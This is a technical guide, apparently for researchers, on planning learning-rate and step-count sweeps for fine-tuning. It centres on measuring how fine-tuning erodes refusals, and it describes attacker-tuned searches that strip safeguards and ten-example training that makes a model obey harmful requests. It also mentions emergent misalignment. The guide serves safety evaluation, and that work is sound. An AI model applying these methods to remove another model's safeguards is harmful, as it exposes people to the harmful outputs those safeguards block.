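# Designing learning-rate and step-count sweeps for fine-tuning under a limited compute budget

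## What a sweep varies and what it costs

Fine-tuning is further training of a model already trained on a large, general body of data. The *fine-tuning* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a training step that adds information about a task or domain to a pre-trained model. Developers use it to adapt language models to particular jobs. Safety researchers study it because it can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models on each of two ordinary instruction datasets, and in all four cases the model became more likely to fulfil unsafe requests.

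How much fine-tuning changes a model's behavior depends on settings chosen before training starts, chiefly the learning rate and the number of training steps, and partly on chance. A sweep is a set of fine-tuning runs that tries several values of these settings. Each run costs money, so the sweep's designer has to decide which values to try and how often to repeat each one.

### Inside a fine-tuning run

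Training proceeds in steps. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples and measures how far the model's predictions fall from the desired answers, a quantity known as the loss. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the model's weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate multiplies every change to the model. Typical values are small, and practitioners write them in scientific notation, where 3e-4 means 0.0003. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* warns that training takes too long if the rate is too low, and that the loss often fails to settle if the rate is too high.

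A learning-rate schedule multiplies the learning rate by a factor that can change at each step. *Tutorial 09*, from the documentation for Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, lists three schedules: constant, linear decay to zero, and cosine decay to zero. With a decaying schedule, "the learning rate" of a run means its peak. Under linear decay, a 1,000-step run is still at 70% of its peak rate at step 300, while a 300-step run has reached zero. A snapshot from the longer run therefore cannot replace the shorter run, and each step count needs its own runs.

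Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. It replaces an n by n weight matrix W with W + BA (with a constant scaling factor on BA), where B is n by r, A is r by n, and the rank r is small. If n is 4,096 and r is 32, W has about 16.8 million entries, and A and B together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that a LoRA training pass takes slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. In its sweeps over 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. According to the lab's *LoRA Primer*, people who switch to LoRA often keep their old learning rate and conclude that LoRA works poorly.

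Two runs with the same data and settings can still produce different models if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the examples and the starting values of the added matrices. Fraser and colleagues repeated each of their runs with five seeds. The harmfulness score varied most for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes through its training data, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of that spread came from random sampling of the model's replies.

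Researchers check whether a run has learned its task by computing the loss on examples held out of training. This validation loss takes little compute because it requires no generated text, and it starts to rise when the model memorises its training examples at the expense of more general learning. It does not measure safety. A safety score, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, requires generating replies to hundreds or thousands of prompts and having another model judge them.

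### The three roles of a hyperparameter

Learning rate and step count are hyperparameters, meaning settings that a person chooses rather than weights that training adjusts. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of its tuning playbook, sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. A nuisance hyperparameter is one that the experimenter must tune separately for each value of the scientific one to make the comparison fair. A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, so the conclusion may not hold at other values. This sorting is useful because the same hyperparameter can have a different role when the question changes, though the playbook presents its advice as opinion, not objective truth.

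The learning rate can take any of the three roles. In the playbook it is nearly always a nuisance, and a short experiment with LoRA variants shows why. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics with ordinary LoRA and with PiSSA, a variant that starts the added matrices from the main components of the original weights. At a rate of 2e-5, with batches of 64, PiSSA scored 13.7% and LoRA 9.1%. At 1.1e-3, LoRA scored 19.8% and PiSSA 15.5%. With each method at its own best rate, the scores were 20.7% and 20.5%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. A comparison at a single rate could therefore have favored either method, depending on the rate chosen.

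Fixing the learning rate saves the compute needed to tune it, which is probably why so many papers do it. Of the 64 LoRA papers that Lee and colleagues surveyed, 46 gave results at a fixed rate. This can be defensible. Fraser and colleagues held the rate at 2e-5 while they compared training on human-written answers with training on the model's own answers to the same questions, and found that training on the model's own answers did far less harm. Because they held the rate at 2e-5, their runs don't show whether the gap would be as wide at 2e-4.

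The playbook advises against treating the learning rate as a scientific hyperparameter, because the best rate may change whenever the training setup does. This advice suits engineers who want the best model, but it fits safety research less well, where the question is often how behaviour changes as training gets stronger. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on subsets of an ordinary instruction dataset at several learning rates and found that smaller rates did less damage to safety. At 1e-5, even the model trained on the subset that the paper's method ranked as riskiest complied with only 13.9% of harmful prompts, far fewer than at higher rates.

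Step count can take the same three roles, but the seed takes none of them. Researchers repeat a run with different seeds to learn how much the score varies, and tuning the seed only picks the luckiest run.

### Four kinds of claim

Papers on fine-tuning and safety make claims of at least four kinds, and a sweep that supports one may be nearly worthless for another.

The easiest claim to support is that an effect can occur. For example, Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics compromised a Llama chat model's safety. To support a claim like this, the sweep must find at least one realistic setting where the safety score differs from the untreated model's by more than seed noise (the standard deviation of the score across runs that differ only in seed). Settings with no effect do not refute the claim, though they limit its importance.

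A claim that one method beats another needs much more. The sweep must show that the methods still differ by more than seed noise after each has had the same number of tuning runs and the same rule for choosing its setting. The rule matters as much as the number of runs. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the trained matrices afterwards to protect refusals. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics, the most accurate LoRA version scored 68.5% on the task and gave harmful replies to 6.9% of unsafe prompts. The most accurate SafeLoRA version scored 67.8% and 3.2%, and the least harmful scored 49.7% and 2.5%. SafeLoRA therefore looks worthwhile if the rule selects for accuracy, but not if it selects for the fewest harmful replies. Safety methods can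 also be sensitive to the learning rate. In the tests in *AsFT* (2025), two rival defences kept harmful replies low only within a narrow band of rates, so a comparison at a single rate outside that band would have made them look ineffective.

Other papers claim that behaviour follows a particular curve as training strength increases, for instance that harm grows with every pass through the data. To support such a claim, a sweep must cover the range with enough points and repeats to distinguish the claimed curve from other plausible ones. The curve can easily change between setups, as published results on passes through the data show. Fraser and colleagues describe one earlier study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one and five passes and another in which it generally rose; in their own runs it rose or stayed level. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened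 over the first two passes and then recovered. These studies used different models, data and judges, and we can't tell from the papers alone which difference is responsible.

The hardest claim to support is that no setting within a stated budget removes a safeguard. The sweep must run a search of stated size, tuned in the attacker's favour, and show that even the most damaging setting found leaves the safety score above a stated threshold. Learning rate is again a nuisance hyperparameter, but now the experimenter tunes it to make the safeguard fail. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran a 40-trial search for each attack on each of 21 open models and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. All 21 models, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0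 to 1 under at least one attack.

### Counting the cost

Some terms make the bookkeeping easier. A run is one fine-tuning job with fixed data, learning rate, step count and seed. A sweep point is one combination of learning rate and step count. A condition is one of the things under comparison, such as a training method or a dataset. If every condition gets the same sweep points and the same number of seeds, then

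total cost = conditions × seeds × sum over sweep points of (training cost + evaluation cost)

The natural unit is the full-run equivalent: the cost of one run at the longest step count in the design, together with its evaluation. Training cost grows in proportion to steps, so short runs are cheap to train. Evaluation cost does not shrink with them, because a model trained for 100 steps has to answer the same prompts as one trained for 1,000. If evaluation takes a share e of a full run, a run of T steps in a design whose longest runs have 1,000 steps costs

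(1 − e) × T/1,000 + e

The share e varies widely between projects, so it is worth working out first. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained 80 configurations per method, saved a model after each of five passes, and tested every saved model on 1,840 safety prompts, which comes to 736,000 replies per method.

For example, a project might tune an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA at learning rates from 3e-5 to 3e-3 for 100, 300 or 1,000 steps. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 3e-4, close to the default of 2.86e-4 that Thinking Machines Lab's *Sweep case study* gives for Llama-3.1-8B. If each step uses 16 examples of 500 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), a full run of 1,000 steps trains on 8 million tokens. The evaluation might use 1,840 prompts of 100 tokens and sample five replies to each, at 450 tokens a reply. For Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*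 lists 44 cents per million tokens of training, 60 cents per million generated and 19.5 cents per million of prompt. At those prices, a full run costs 3.52 dollars to train and 2.66 dollars to evaluate, excluding the cost of a judge, so e is about 0.43.

A straightforward way to cover this range is a full grid of five learning rates (3e-5, 1e-4, 3e-4, 1e-3 and 3e-3), all three step counts, three seeds and two conditions, such as ordinary LoRA and a variant meant to protect refusals. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 runs, 30 at each step count.

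| Steps | Training (dollars) | Evaluation (dollars) | Full-run equivalents per run | Runs | Full-run equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 2.66 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| 300 | 1.06 | 2.66 | 0.6 | 30 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3.52 | 2.66 | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |
| All | | | | 90 | 63 |

This grid exceeds a budget of 48 full-run equivalents by about a third, even with each short run counted as a fraction of a full run. If evaluation takes a fraction e of a full run, the grid uses 42 + 48e full-run equivalents, so it exceeds the budget only when e is more than 1/8. Sampling one reply per prompt instead of five reduces the total to 48.3. Also evaluating in batches of 64 examples reduces it to about 44, which fits the budget. Some conditions can also share training runs. SafeLoRA modifies a model already trained with LoRA, so comparing the two requires only one set of training runs but two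 sets of evaluations.

The 90 runs cost about $390, which many projects could afford. At the listed prices for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the same token counts would cost about $20,600. Most projects also want to test more than one model or dataset, which adds to the cost.

Removing one learning rate reduces the total from 63 to 50.4, which is still above the limit of 48. Removing the 100-step runs reduces it to exactly 48, and removing the third seed reduces it to 42. The shortest runs are especially important for supporting a claim about training strength, while multiple seeds are especially important for showing that one method beats another.

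## Choosing the range and spacing of learning rates

A sweep with one fewer learning rate uses less compute, but it either widens a gap between the remaining rates or shortens the range. How much that matters depends on how quickly results worsen away from the best rate.

### Why the spacing is a ratio

The learning rate multiplies every update, so learning rates are best compared by ratio. Going from 1e-4 to 2e-4 doubles each step, but the same absolute increase from 1e-3 to 1.1e-3 lengthens it by only 10%. An equally spaced grid therefore wastes most of its points. Five equally spaced values from 3e-5 to 3e-3 would be 3e-5, 7.7e-4, 1.5e-3, 2.3e-3 and 3e-3. The top four are within a factor of four of one another, while the second is 26 times the first. Thinking Machines Lab's default for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.86e-4, falls in the gap between the first two.

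A log-spaced grid keeps the ratio between neighbouring learning rates constant. In the running example, the five rates are spaced by a ratio of √10, or about 3.2, and then rounded. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) recommends starting with a logarithmic scale for any setting that must be positive.

A grid whose neighboring learning rates differ by a factor of r needs 1 + ln R / ln r points, rounded up, to cover a range whose top is R times its bottom. Covering two decades (R = 100) takes 3 points with a factor of 10, 5 with √10, and 8 with 2.

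### What a coarse grid costs

Let x be the natural logarithm of the learning rate and x* its best value. Near the best value, assume that

loss = L* + ½h(x − x*)² + seed noise

Here L* is the lowest expected loss, and the curvature h measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best learning rate. Ignoring noise, regret is the expected loss at the best rate on the grid minus L*.

Neighbouring grid points are ln r apart. In the worst case x* lies exactly halfway between two of them, at a distance of (ln r)/2 from each, and the regret is

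½h × ((ln r)/2)² = h(ln r)²/8

If x* is equally likely to lie anywhere between two neighbours, its distance from the nearer one is uniform between 0 and (ln r)/2, and the mean squared distance is (ln r)²/12. Multiplying by ½h gives an average regret of h(ln r)²/24, a third of the worst case.

In both formulas, regret is proportional to the square of the log spacing, so halving the spacing cuts regret to a quarter while roughly doubling the number of runs. For a sweep covering two decades of learning rates, going from a ratio of 10 to √10 adds two runs and removes 75% of the original regret. Halving the log spacing again, to a ratio of about 1.8, adds four more runs and removes only another 19%.

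Seed noise sets a floor on useful spacing. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss across seeds, the worst regret equals σ when

ln r = √(8σ/h)

The expected loss is within σ of the best for learning rates up to a distance of √(2σ/h) on either side of the optimum. A grid with a spacing of 2√(2σ/h), the full width of this region, always has a point in it, so a finer grid can improve the expected loss by less than one σ. A finer grid may also have several points in the region, and one run at each cannot reliably rank them.

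Nobody knows h before the sweep, but three neighbouring points are enough to estimate it. If their losses are L₁, L₂ and L₃ in order of learning rate, then

h ≈ (L₁ − 2L₂ + L₃)/(ln r)²

For example, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a language model with LoRA to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Halving the planned learning rate raised the score by 1.67 percentage points and doubling it lowered the score by 5.82. Counting lost points as the loss, h is (5.82 − 1.67)/(ln 2)², or about 8.6 points. The regrets for this curvature are:

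| Ratio between neighbours | Points for two decades | Worst regret (points) | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| √10 (about 3.2) | 5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If seed noise were one point, spacing the rates more closely than a ratio of about 2.6 would not be useful, so five rates would be nearly enough and eight would be too many. With one run per rate, the estimate of h has a standard deviation of √6 × σ/(ln r)². For a ratio of 2 and σ of one point, that is 5.1, more than half the estimate. The classifier experiment avoided most of this noise by using 8 to 15 seeds at each rate.

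The simplest reading is that the planned rate was too high. Halving it helped, doubling it hurt much more, and a parabola through the three points peaks at about 0.54 times the planned rate. The larger effect of doubling doesn't show that the curve is lopsided, because a parabola can pass through any three points. Checking whether the curve is symmetric would take at least a fourth point.

An earlier learning-rate search in the same paper, on a different classifier, also shows that a fine grid can reveal little. The three lowest rates scored within 0.30 points of one another. The best of them beat the original setting by 1.34 points, but chance alone would give the best of five rates an advantage of 1.03 points.

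### Testing the quadratic shape

Any smooth curve looks like a parabola close enough to its minimum. Lourie and colleagues tested how far from the minimum this holds in practice, using three tasks: training a 33-million-parameter Llama model from scratch, fine-tuning the text classifier DeBERTaV3 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and training the image classifier ResNet18. For each task, they trained 1,024 models with randomly drawn settings. The learning rates spanned a factor of 1,000 for DeBERTaV3 and 10,000 for the other two.

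The researchers worked out how the scores from a random search should be distributed if the score is a quadratic function of the settings plus normally distributed noise, rather than plotting loss against learning rate. The share of random draws within a small regret δ of the best grows in proportion to √δ if one setting matters and to δ if two do. In all three searches, the predicted distribution closely fitted the better-scoring draws, which made up 44% of the total for the Llama model, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18.

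The search for DeBERTaV3 varied five settings, but the estimated number that mattered was one. The estimate does not identify which one, though learning rate is the natural candidate.

In a separate test of the noise, the researchers retrained eight ResNet18 settings 128 times each. The settings were evenly spaced in rank from poor to the best in the search. Scores were normally distributed at all but the worst setting. Their standard deviation was about 0.12 percentage points of error at the better settings and larger at the bad ones. Assuming a single standard deviation is therefore reasonable near the optimum, but a sweep's extreme points are likely to be noisier and may need more seeds.

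These results make the parabola a sensible planning assumption for a grid one or two decades wide. They are weaker evidence about any particular LoRA sweep, because none of the three tasks used LoRA or a model with billions of parameters, and the researchers judged by eye where the quadratic region began. The assumption also fails at high learning rates, where training can break down.

### Where the best rates fall

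The largest recent sweep of fine-tuning learning rates is in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). It covered six Qwen3 models and three Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All nine were dense, meaning they use every weight for every token. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples from one of four customer datasets. The LoRA runs used four batch sizes and five learning rates over the running example's range, 3e-5 to 3e-3. A smaller set of full fine-tuning runs used four rates from 3e-6 to 1e-4. Together, the two sets made 1,008 planned combinations, or cells.

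The best learning rate for LoRA was about 1e-3 at every model size and in both model families, while the best for full fine-tuning was near 3e-5. Using 1e-3 for every LoRA run raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with choosing the best rate for each cell. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural; an increase of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct tokens about 1% less probability on average.) At a batch size of 16, the average increase from using one rate throughout was 0.0008 nats for LoRA and 0.0048 for full fine-tuning. The LoRA rate of 1e-3 was also the best of the five tested in 13 of 16 cells on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

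The word "flat" needs some care. Neighbouring rates differ by a factor of about three, so if the best grid point is 1e-3, the true optimum could be anywhere from about 5.5e-4 to 1.7e-3. The quoted loss increases are relative to the best grid point, so they leave out any extra loss from the grid missing the true optimum. All runs used fixed seeds, so the results don't show whether 0.0008 nats is larger than seed noise.

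Training was much less reliable at 3e-3, the top of the range. The analysis excluded 38 runs that failed to beat the untrained model's validation loss. All were LoRA runs at 3e-3, and they make up about a quarter of the 144 runs at that rate. They include all 16 Llama-3.1-8B runs at 3e-3. Another 24 runs, also all at 3e-3, finished well above their lowest loss. The best rate is therefore one grid step below a rate at which training often fails, and the parabola badly understates the harm from overshooting. A three-point grid of 3e-5, 3e-4 and 3e-3 would have missed the best rate and put a third of its runs at a rate where many fail.

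The authors work for Baseten, which sells training services, and a recipe that needs no tuning helps to sell them. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the sweep on private customer data. However, the authors report failures at 3e-3, which are unlikely to help sales, and the main finding is easy to check on public data with a few runs.

### Default formulas

A default rate gives the grid a centre. Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* provides a formula based on the model's hidden size H, the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model:

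learning rate = 5e-5 × M × (2000/H)^P

M is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. The exponent P is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. With H at 4,096, the LoRA rate is 4.7e-4 for Qwen3-8B and 2.86e-4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Thinking Machines, which also sells fine-tuning, reports that using the formula gives a loss less than 0.5% above the best. For a best loss of 1.7 nats, that would be an increase of less than 0.0085 nats, about the same as the increase O'Neill and colleagues report for their single rate.

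The two sources agree about Qwen. The Thinking Machines formula has an exponent of 0.0775 for Qwen, which lowers the rate by only 5% when the hidden size doubles, too little for an ordinary grid to detect. Its exponent for Llama is 0.781, which lowers the rate by 42%. O'Neill and colleagues fitted a similar formula and found a LoRA exponent statistically indistinguishable from zero in both families. However, they had only three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Across those sizes, the Thinking Machines formula changes the rate by a factor of 1.7, less than one step of their grid, so their sweep was poorly suited to detecting the change. Their failures at 3e-3 were concentrated in larger models, which suggests that the highest usable rate falls with size, even if the best rate hardly changes.

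Sources disagree on the best learning rate for Llama-3.1-8B. Thinking Machines Lab swept six rates from 1e-5 to 3e-3 and found the lowest final training loss at 3e-4, while O'Neill and colleagues recommend 1e-3. Differences in data, batch size and the number of steps could all contribute.

The best learning rate could also depend on the constant that multiplies LoRA's added matrices, because it scales the effect of every update. This constant is usually α/r, where α is a hyperparameter and r is the rank. O'Neill and colleagues used α = 32 and rank 64, a factor of 0.5. A project with a factor of 2 should expect a lower best rate, so a paper that reports a LoRA learning rate without α and the rank has left out part of the configuration.

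A grid with ratio √10 makes the choice of default less important. The running example includes both 3e-4 and 1e-3, plus at least one point below 3e-4 and one above 1e-3.

### Extending the grid

If the best learning rate lies at either end of the grid, the sweep has not located the optimum. The edge rule is to add points beyond that end, at the same ratio, until the best one has a worse neighbour on each side. Thinking Machines Lab similarly advises widening the range if the plot doesn't show the full U-shaped curve. Lourie and colleagues note that random search finds good settings faster with tighter bounds, but only if those bounds still contain the optimum.

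A range that stops short of the optimum usually causes more regret than coarse spacing does. If the optimum lies one grid step, ln r, beyond the last point, the regret is ½h(ln r)², four times the worst regret inside the grid. Regret outside the grid also has no upper limit, because the optimum may be even further away.

A failed run at the top of the range is useful because it counts as a worse neighbour, even though its safety score is of little interest. It can also take less compute, since a run that fails on validation loss can skip the safety evaluation. In the running example, a 1,000-step run at 3e-3 that fails this way uses about 0.57 full-run equivalents instead of 1.

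If the learning rate at the end of the range beats its neighbour by less than about one σ, the difference may be noise. In that case, testing one more learning rate beyond the end is usually more informative than repeating a run. Each training method needs its own range check, since a range that brackets the optimum for one can miss it for another.

The edge rule also works only with a score that is best at some intermediate learning rate, as task loss is. A safety score is often best at a learning rate of zero, which leaves every refusal intact. If the rule were applied to refusals alone, it would keep extending the grid to lower learning rates until the model learned nothing.

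### When the loss is flat but the safety score is not

The derivation so far treats all learning rates near the bottom of the loss curve as almost interchangeable. This is its main weakness for safety research, because two rates with nearly the same loss can produce very different refusal behaviour. At the loss optimum the slope of the loss is zero, so moving x by a small amount d raises the loss by only ½hd². The safety score usually has a nonzero slope s at that point, so the same move changes it by about s × d. Halving the log spacing therefore quarters the regret in loss but only halves the difference in safety score between neighbouring points.

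In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) plotted new-task performance and the loss of earlier abilities against learning rate. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and bar-exam questions, at seven rates from 5e-6 to 1e-4 with three seeds. They tested nine earlier abilities, including refusal of harmful prompts and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). The loss of earlier abilities varied sharply among rates that scored within 3 percentage points of the best on the new task. On chemistry, the setting chosen by task score alone scored 2.2 points higher on the task than the setting chosen by also counting earlier abilities, but it lost 7.1 more points on those abilities.

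Their reruns of settings from earlier papers show how large the difference can be:

| Model and new task | Learning rate and batch size | Change on new task (points) | Change in earlier abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 1e-5, 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 5e-5, 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 1e-5, 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 5e-5, 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
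| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 5e-6, 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 5e-5, 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |

Batch size changes along with learning rate in these pairs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the rate. The last column averages five tests for Llama, two of them about safety, and six tests of general ability for Qwen. Even so, choosing settings by new-task score alone would have meant picking the damaging one in two of the three pairs. Training loss wouldn't have helped either, since Joshi and colleagues tracked it and saw no noticeable difference between settings that destroyed earlier abilities and settings that preserved them.

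In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at different learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. The models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Their proposed explanation is that reaching a given loss in large steps moves the model's internal representations further from the original ones than reaching it in small steps. They measured how far each update rotated the representations, and found that the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss grew more slowly.

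LoRA does not seem to remove the problem. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B with many combinations of settings and looked for runs that beat the original model on every test, both in the new domain and outside it. Four of the top five runs used a learning rate of 5e-5, a twentieth of the rate O'Neill and colleagues recommend. Three of the five had an effective step (learning rate times α/r) of 1.25e-5, a fortieth of the 5e-4 in the recommended recipe. The data and tests differ, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how far apart the two optima can be.

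Studies that measure harmful replies directly mostly point the same way:

- Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, trained three models on seven tasks at 2e-5 and 2e-4. The higher rate generally improved task accuracy, and it substantially increased compliance with harmful requests in all three models on most tasks. Someone tuning for accuracy would be drawn towards the less safe model.
- *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) trained on unusual examples from an ordinary dataset. Above 5e-5, harmfulness rose to a plateau. A sweep with all its points on such a plateau would wrongly suggest that learning rate makes no difference.
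- Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, reduced unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% while keeping the model useful, by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps well.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports an exception, in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model was trained for one pass on worked reasoning examples. Its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a learning rate of 5e-5, and to 40.5% at the lower rate of 1e-5. A second pass at 1e-5 barely improved the score. The tests did not measure refusals, but the result is a reason not to assume that the lowest rate is always the safest.

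Sometimes the loss does track safety. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice. Misalignment generally grew as training loss fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference. This makes sense if the training data teach the harmful behaviour. When the data are harmless and the model loses refusals as a side effect, there is less reason to expect the loss to reflect the damage.

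O'Neill and colleagues had another model judge the output of 220 fine-tuned models on the task each had trained for. Lower validation loss generally went with higher quality when the base model, dataset and tuning method were the same. Validation loss is therefore a reasonable way to find the basin (the range of learning rates whose loss is within a small margin of the best) for the trained task. When the claim is about safety, however, it is a poor basis for choosing among rates inside the basin.

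Researchers testing a safety claim should therefore measure the safety score at every rate in the basin and state in advance how they will choose among them. One rule Joshi and colleagues use is to pick the setting with the largest task gain among those that lose no more than 2 points of earlier ability. To support a claim that a safeguard withstands fine-tuning, researchers should instead pick the most harmful rate at which the model still learns the task.

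Direct measurement is feasible even for large sweeps. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) evaluated all 108 combinations of learning rate, number of passes and batch size on two tests of unsafe replies and one of excessive refusal. A smaller set of tests may also be enough to choose a setting. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, one test each of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal led to the same choices as the full set of nine.

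The learning rate probably affects absolute safety scores more than rankings. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, the learning rate changed how much harm training did, but not the order of the five training subsets from most to least harmful. A defence that works only in a narrow range of learning rates, like the two in the *AsFT* tests, could still rank above another defence at one rate and below it at a different rate.

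For the running example, the five rates spaced by a factor of √10 remain a good starting grid, but the low end deserves more attention than it would based on loss alone. If 3e-5 is the best rate under a rule that counts refusals as well as task performance, the edge rule applies and the next run should be at 1e-5.

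## Choosing step counts together with learning rates

The running example uses five learning rates for runs of 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, and the best rate may depend on the run length. A low rate with many steps can have roughly the same effect as a high rate with few. A sweep that varies only one of the two settings can therefore lead to wrong conclusions about both.

### How far a run can move the weights

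In plain gradient descent, a weight with a large gradient takes a large step. Most fine-tuning uses a different rule, Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out a small constant and a correction for the first few steps, the rule is

change in weight = −learning rate × m/√v

If the gradient stays the same from step to step, m/√v is 1 or −1 however large the gradient is, and the weight moves by exactly the learning rate. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks towards zero while v does not, so the steps get smaller. Kingma and Ba (2014), who introduced Adam, therefore treat the learning rate as an approximate limit on how far any weight moves in one step.

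A weight can exceed this limit if its gradient has long been zero and then suddenly appears. At the usual settings, it can then move about 3.2 times the learning rate in one step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives a strict worst case of ten times the learning rate. Such jumps require an unusual gradient history, which is unlikely to develop in a short run. A bound in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) implies that no weight can move more than about 10.2 times the learning rate in ten steps at a constant rate.

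Adding up the steps gives a rough limit for the whole run:

total movement ≤ learning rate × steps

This limit assumes a constant learning rate. Under linear or cosine decay to zero, the average rate is half the peak, so the limit is half as large. With linear decay, 1,000 steps at 3e-4, 300 steps at 1e-3 and 100 steps at 3e-3 all have a limit of about 0.15. Ignoring rounding, the 15 combinations in the running example have only seven distinct products of learning rate and step count.

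With LoRA, the limit applies to the entries of the added matrices A and B. B normally starts at zero, so if no entry can move more than S and the starting entries of A are no larger than a, then no entry of BA can exceed r × S × (a + S), where r is the rank. This bound grows roughly in proportion to S when S is much smaller than a, and to S² when S is much larger. The learning rate and step count affect it only through S, so runs with the same product of learning rate and step count have the same limit.

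A run's gradients determine how much of the limit it uses. A weight whose gradient never changes sign travels the full distance, learning rate × steps. If the sign is random at each step, the weight's typical distance from its starting point grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps could therefore multiply the distance by about 3 to 10.

### When the product predicts the result

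The product of learning rate and step count is most useful for estimating how soon an effect will appear. *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023) trained a model on harmful data at several learning rates and for different numbers of epochs (passes through the data). At higher rates, harmful behaviour appeared in earlier epochs, as expected from the product. Higher rates also made training unstable and weakened the model's ability to follow instructions.

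Pre-training sweeps in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (Bjorck et al., 2024) show that the best learning rate falls as runs get longer, but much more slowly than it would if the best product of learning rate and step count stayed constant. With a constant product, a run ten times as long would need a tenth of the rate. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), the best rate is proportional to about the −1/3 power of run length, so a tenfold longer run needs a rate about 2.2 times lower. Some theoretical derivations give a power of −1/2, which the same paper found too steep.

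In fine-tuning, the best learning rate may depend even less on step count. O'Neill and colleagues used batches of 8 to 64 examples, so one pass through 5,000 examples took between 78 and 625 steps. If the best rate were inversely proportional to step count, it would have been eight times higher in the shortest runs than in the longest. It was about 1.6 times higher in the smaller Qwen models and no higher in the Llama models. Larger batches also give less noisy gradients, which usually favours higher rates, so run length alone probably explains less than the 1.6-fold increase.

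The running example can therefore use the same five rates for all three run lengths. The expected shift between 100 and 1,000 steps is smaller than the factor of 3.2 between adjacent rates, so the best rate should move down by at most one grid point.

The product also doesn't account for the size of individual steps, which at high rates can be too large for training to settle. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports average test scores of 51.0 at 3e-5, 51.3 at 5e-5 and 47.6 at 5e-4 for continued pre-training of an 8-billion-parameter model. A shorter run at 5e-4 would reduce the total movement but not the size of each step.

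The product of learning rate and step count also doesn't account for the data, so it is comparable only between runs on the same data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten conversations that taught it to be absolutely obedient. After three epochs at 5e-5, which is only three steps, the model gave harmful answers to 54.2% of test prompts. When they instead trained the model for five epochs on the ordinary Alpaca instruction dataset, the product was about 260 times larger, but the rate of harmful answers was 13.0%.

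### Changing the schedule

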